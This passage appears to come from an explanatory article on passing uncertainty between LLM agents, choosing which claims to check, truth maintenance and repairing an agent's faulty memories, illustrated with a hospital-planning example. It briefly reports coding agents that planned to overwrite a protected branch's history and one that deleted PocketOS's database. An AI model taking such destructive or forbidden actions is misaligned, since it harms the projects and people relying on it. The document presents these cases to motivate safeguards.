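Ganguly and colleagues tested this on teams of four agents running on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. IE-Prop raised the AUROC for the final agent by about 0.05 on average, compared with a version that used the receiver's output but not the messages it had received. The gain was smallest, about 0.02, when the agents were arranged in a chain. PropUQ-MAS, an existing method, did better than IE-Prop in four of the six chain comparisons with the largest model on mathematics and medical questions.

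In a separate test on chains, carrying risk estimates over several steps raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. (The abstract gives this gain as 0.03 instead of 0.024.) Both values are closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect detection (1). IE-Prop also needs past runs with each agent's output labelled right or wrong. It can score an exchange only after the receiver has answered, so it can help select answers for review but can't stop the receiver from using a bad message.

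In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who also described confidence laundering, have the sender pass on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed piece of the model's internal state. When the receiver finds new evidence, a small trained network adjusts the weights. For example, 240,000 might have a weight of 0.7 and 360,000 a weight of 0.3. If the evidence multiplies the second weight by 4.5, it becomes 1.35, and dividing by the new total of 2.05 gives 360,000 a probability of about 66%.

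In tests with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four question sets, LProp separated right from wrong answers better than four existing methods and had the highest answer score in all eight combinations. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, for example, it answered 83.1% correctly, compared with 78.7% for the best alternative. It also used 61.2% fewer tokens than AUQ, which has the model assess its uncertainty in text, and 71.1% fewer than UProp, which samples alternative runs. Token counts leave out some of the extra computation, so the time saved may be smaller.

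LProp requires access to a model's internal states, which most commercial services do not provide. Its trained parts also fit one model's internal representation, so changing the model may require retraining them.

### When there is no doubt to pass on

Both methods work best when the sender's signals reflect its uncertainty. A model that copies the figure 240,000 from an outdated page, the only one it found, may show no uncertainty in its token probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence, so the next agent receives the same signals as it would if the page were current.

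Passing on such confidence can make an error harder to correct. Suppose the true figure is 360,000, and the receiver finds evidence that favours it over 240,000 by ten to one. If the sender gave 240,000 a probability of 60% and 360,000 the other 40%, the evidence raises the probability of 360,000 to 87%. If the sender gave 240,000 a probability of 99% and 360,000 the other 1%, 240,000 is still about ten times as likely as 360,000 after the evidence is counted.

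LProp has a further problem with open-ended questions, because it builds its list of candidates from four sampled answers. If all four are 240,000, the list contains only that figure and an "other" category. New evidence can shift weight to "other" but not to 360,000, because that figure isn't on the list.

City B's figure comes from an undated page, no second source supports it, and the whole comparison depends on it. The model's confidence does not reflect these facts, so a system should also use its provenance record to choose what to check.

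### Which claims are worth checking

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *L* the cost of its consequences if it is, *d* the chance that a check catches the error in time, and *k* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the system pays *k* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. The check is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *k*

The table applies this rule to invented figures.

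| Check | *p* | *L* | *d* | Expected saving | *k* | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a second source for City B's population | 10% | $1,000 | 60% | $60 | $2 | yes |
| Ask the model again with the same page | 10% | $1,000 | 0% | $0 | $0.10 | no |
| Repeat the division | 0.1% | $1,000 | 99% | $0.99 | $0.01 | yes |
| Look up the year a hospital opened, which nothing else uses | 10% | $5 | 60% | $0.30 | $2 | no |

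In the second row, checking an important claim is a waste even if it takes little effort, because the check cannot catch an error in the page. A check can also reject a true claim. If it does so with probability *f*, causing a loss of *F*, the check is worthwhile only if the saving exceeds *k* + (1 − *p*)*fF* instead of *k*.

Lin and colleagues define a broader quantity, the intervention advantage, as the gain in expected usefulness from intervening now instead of letting the agent continue. A high risk of failure doesn't guarantee a gain. For example, if no current population figure exists, another search won't help, however doubtful the old figure is. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have no standard methods or benchmarks for estimating the advantage, and the values in the simpler rule are also partly guesses.

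The rule favours checking premises that many other claims depend on, because *L* includes the cost of every claim that fails with them. Suppose 20 conclusions depend on City B's population, and each would cost $10 if wrong. The population figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each conclusion also has a 5% chance of containing an error of its own. A check costs $2 and catches 60% of errors.

Checking the population saves 0.05 × $200 × 0.6 = $6 on average. A single conclusion is almost twice as likely to be wrong (9.75%), but checking it saves only 0.0975 × $10 × 0.6 = $0.59. Only the population is worth checking, although a system that checked the least certain claims first would start with the conclusions. The best time to check the population is before the agent has built anything on it, rather than at a fixed interval of nine steps.

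Counting dependants is only a rough guide to *L*, since a conclusion may stay the same when its premise changes. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) test this directly for agents that keep records between tasks. Their software changes or removes one record, has the agent plan again with everything else the same, and compares the new proposed action with the original. If the action changes, the record is "decision-critical" and needs checking.

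The result depends on the replacement value, because a small change to City B's population would leave City B ahead and make the record look unimportant. The agent may also change its plan by chance, so one comparison is weak evidence.

### Withdrawing a claim and its consequences

If the check shows that 240,000 is out of date, correcting that one figure isn't enough. Researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s with truth maintenance systems, which record why a program holds each belief. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) used these records to find the assumptions behind a belief and to update the other beliefs when an assumption was withdrawn.

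*From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes the version Doyle published in 1979, in which a belief is "in" if the program currently accepts it and "out" if it does not. A justification lists beliefs that together support another one. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), which adapts Doyle's approach to a company's shared records, explains that a claim needs only one justification, but every item in that justification has to hold.

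| Belief | Justification | Status after withdrawing 240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| City A has 3.0 beds per 1,000 | 1,200 beds and 400,000 people | in |
| City B has 3.75 beds per 1,000 | 900 beds and 240,000 people | out |
| City B is better supplied | Both ratios | out |
| City A should get priority for new hospitals | City B is better supplied | out |

By following the justifications, the system also finds the rule about new hospitals, which a search for "240,000" would miss. "Out" means that the belief has lost its support, not that it is false. If an inspector had separately reported that City B was better supplied, the comparison would have a second justification and stay "in", along with the rule. That would be right only if the inspector's population figure didn't come from the same old page.

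The justifications also help when two claims conflict. If the district populations contradict City B's total, the system can trace the conflict back to those figures and the old page. It doesn't need to reconsider the bed counts, as it might if it undid its most recent steps in order. Doyle called this kind of tracing dependency-directed backtracking, and it narrows down the possible sources of the error but doesn't choose between them.

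Doyle's system keeps one current set of beliefs. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version, as *PACMI* (2026) summarises it, instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so several possibilities can exist side by side. For the hospital question, the bed counts and City A's population are the same in both cases, so the labels differ only in City B's population:

| Conclusion | Assumed population of City B |
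|---|---|
| City B has 3.75 beds per 1,000 and is better supplied | 240,000 |
| City B has 2.5 beds per 1,000 and City A is better supplied | 360,000 |

The system can keep both conclusions until someone checks the population, and the labels show that this check will settle the question. The disadvantage is that every assumption that may or may not hold doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty assumptions have more than a million.

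### Who writes the justifications?

Doyle's and de Kleer's programs, like databases, could record each justification exactly, but a language model produces no such record. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) states that rerunning the model cannot recover it. The paper's solution is to store the supporting evidence while an agent builds a collection of linked facts. Withdrawing a source then requires only operations on the stored sets of evidence, with no model calls. These operations took 1 to 21 milliseconds in a collection of 24,381 items, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the links.

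When nobody has recorded the links between statements, a system can use a model to infer them. *TRACE* (2026) first scans broadly for earlier statements that a new observation might invalidate, then checks each one against the observation. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains does not. Both stages rely on a model's judgement, and the paper acknowledges that they may miss some dependencies.

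A repair can also stop halfway, for instance because no current population figure is available yet. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) therefore proposes keeping a list of failed checks and including them, with everything that depends on them, in the next revision. Otherwise, the record that the population was still in doubt might be lost.

### Repairing an agent's memory

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, apply the same idea to agents that have already used a bad memory. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who surveyed provenance.) Their method is a form of rollback, which means returning to the state before an error and redoing the steps that depended on it. It starts from a memory that someone has already identified as faulty and works as follows:

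1. Build a graph of the recorded links between memories, claims, tool calls and answers.
2. Follow the links forward from the faulty memory.
3. Keep any affected step that also has a source outside the affected part.
4. Delete the faulty memory, put certain memories derived from it out of use, and mark the unsupported steps as invalid.
5. Repeat only those steps that the final answer needs.

The third step is lenient because it keeps a claim if even one unaffected source supports part of it. For example, it would keep a plan that sets both a destination and a budget if an unaffected source supported only the destination.

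On 150 test cases about shopping, travel and customer support, the method produced a correct new answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a language model judged what to repair. It also made 41.8% fewer model calls and kept all the sound memories. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the error came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method.

These percentages fit a count of recurrences among the recovered cases only, 34 of 128 for rollback and 14 of 116 for the language model. If the researchers calculated them this way, rollback produced 94 lasting repairs and the language model 102. Rollback would then be better at correcting the current answer but slightly worse at preventing the error from returning.

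One reason may be how the method handles derived memories. It deactivates an unsupported memory only if that memory still contains a detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier. The memory that City A should get priority for new hospitals contains no such detail, so it would stay active even though the graph shows it has lost its support.

Deleting a bad record also leaves a gap. Without the 240,000 figure, the hospital agent can't compare the cities. StateWise therefore tries to replace the record before the agent acts on it. It first checks the record's source, age and scope. It then looks up facts that a program can observe without changing anything, and asks the developer about their intentions. It saves the confirmed value for later tasks and keeps the old one with the evidence against it.

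In one example, a coding agent's record wrongly lists a branch (a separate line of work on a program) as unprotected, so the agent plans to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids. StateWise checks the branch, corrects the record and has the agent plan again. The agent then submits its changes for review instead.

In 150 coding cases with corrupted records, an agent with StateWise was right 93.3% of the time and took no unsafe actions. The same kind of agent without it was right 38.7% of the time. These cases suit the method because a program can often look up the true state of a project. City B's population is harder to confirm because a query may only return the old page.

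Peng and colleagues also looked for this kind of failure in 100 real coding sessions. A model identified 60 possible cases in which outdated information led to a bad result, and 40 remained after a check of the cited passages and their order. The researchers call these 40 cases "candidate" chains, and the count does not establish that 40% of sessions fail this way.

### Actions that cannot be undone

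Rollback can restore an agent's records, but it can't undo outside effects such as a sent email. Wang and colleagues point out that repeating a step with outside effects requires either a system that can return to its earlier state or a separate action that compensates for the first. Sending a correction after a false report is one way to compensate, but it can't reverse a decision the reader has already made.

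Checking an action beforehand is worth more when the action cannot be undone. Suppose a wrong action costs $10,000 if it stands. If it is reversible, and someone notices 80% of such errors in time to undo them for $100 each, the average cost of an error is 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,080. If it is irreversible, each error costs the full $10,000. With a 1% chance of error and a check that catches 90% of errors, the expected saving is about $19 for the reversible action and $90 for the irreversible one. Paying $50 for a person to confirm the action is therefore worthwhile only if it is irreversible.

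Confirmation also has to test the assumption behind an action. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database assumed that the storage volume belonged only to the test environment. A "Delete this volume?" prompt might have caught the mistake, but a query listing the systems that used the volume would have tested the assumption directly. People can get used to approving requests, as Peng and colleagues note, so asking them to confirm every harmless step may make them less careful with the few that could do harm.

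StateWise runs a second check after the agent revises its plan, because a correct record does not guarantee a safe action. It stops the agent if the action depends on a premise that is still unresolved. If the action can wait, such as publishing the hospital ranking, the agent can save a draft while someone looks for a current population figure.
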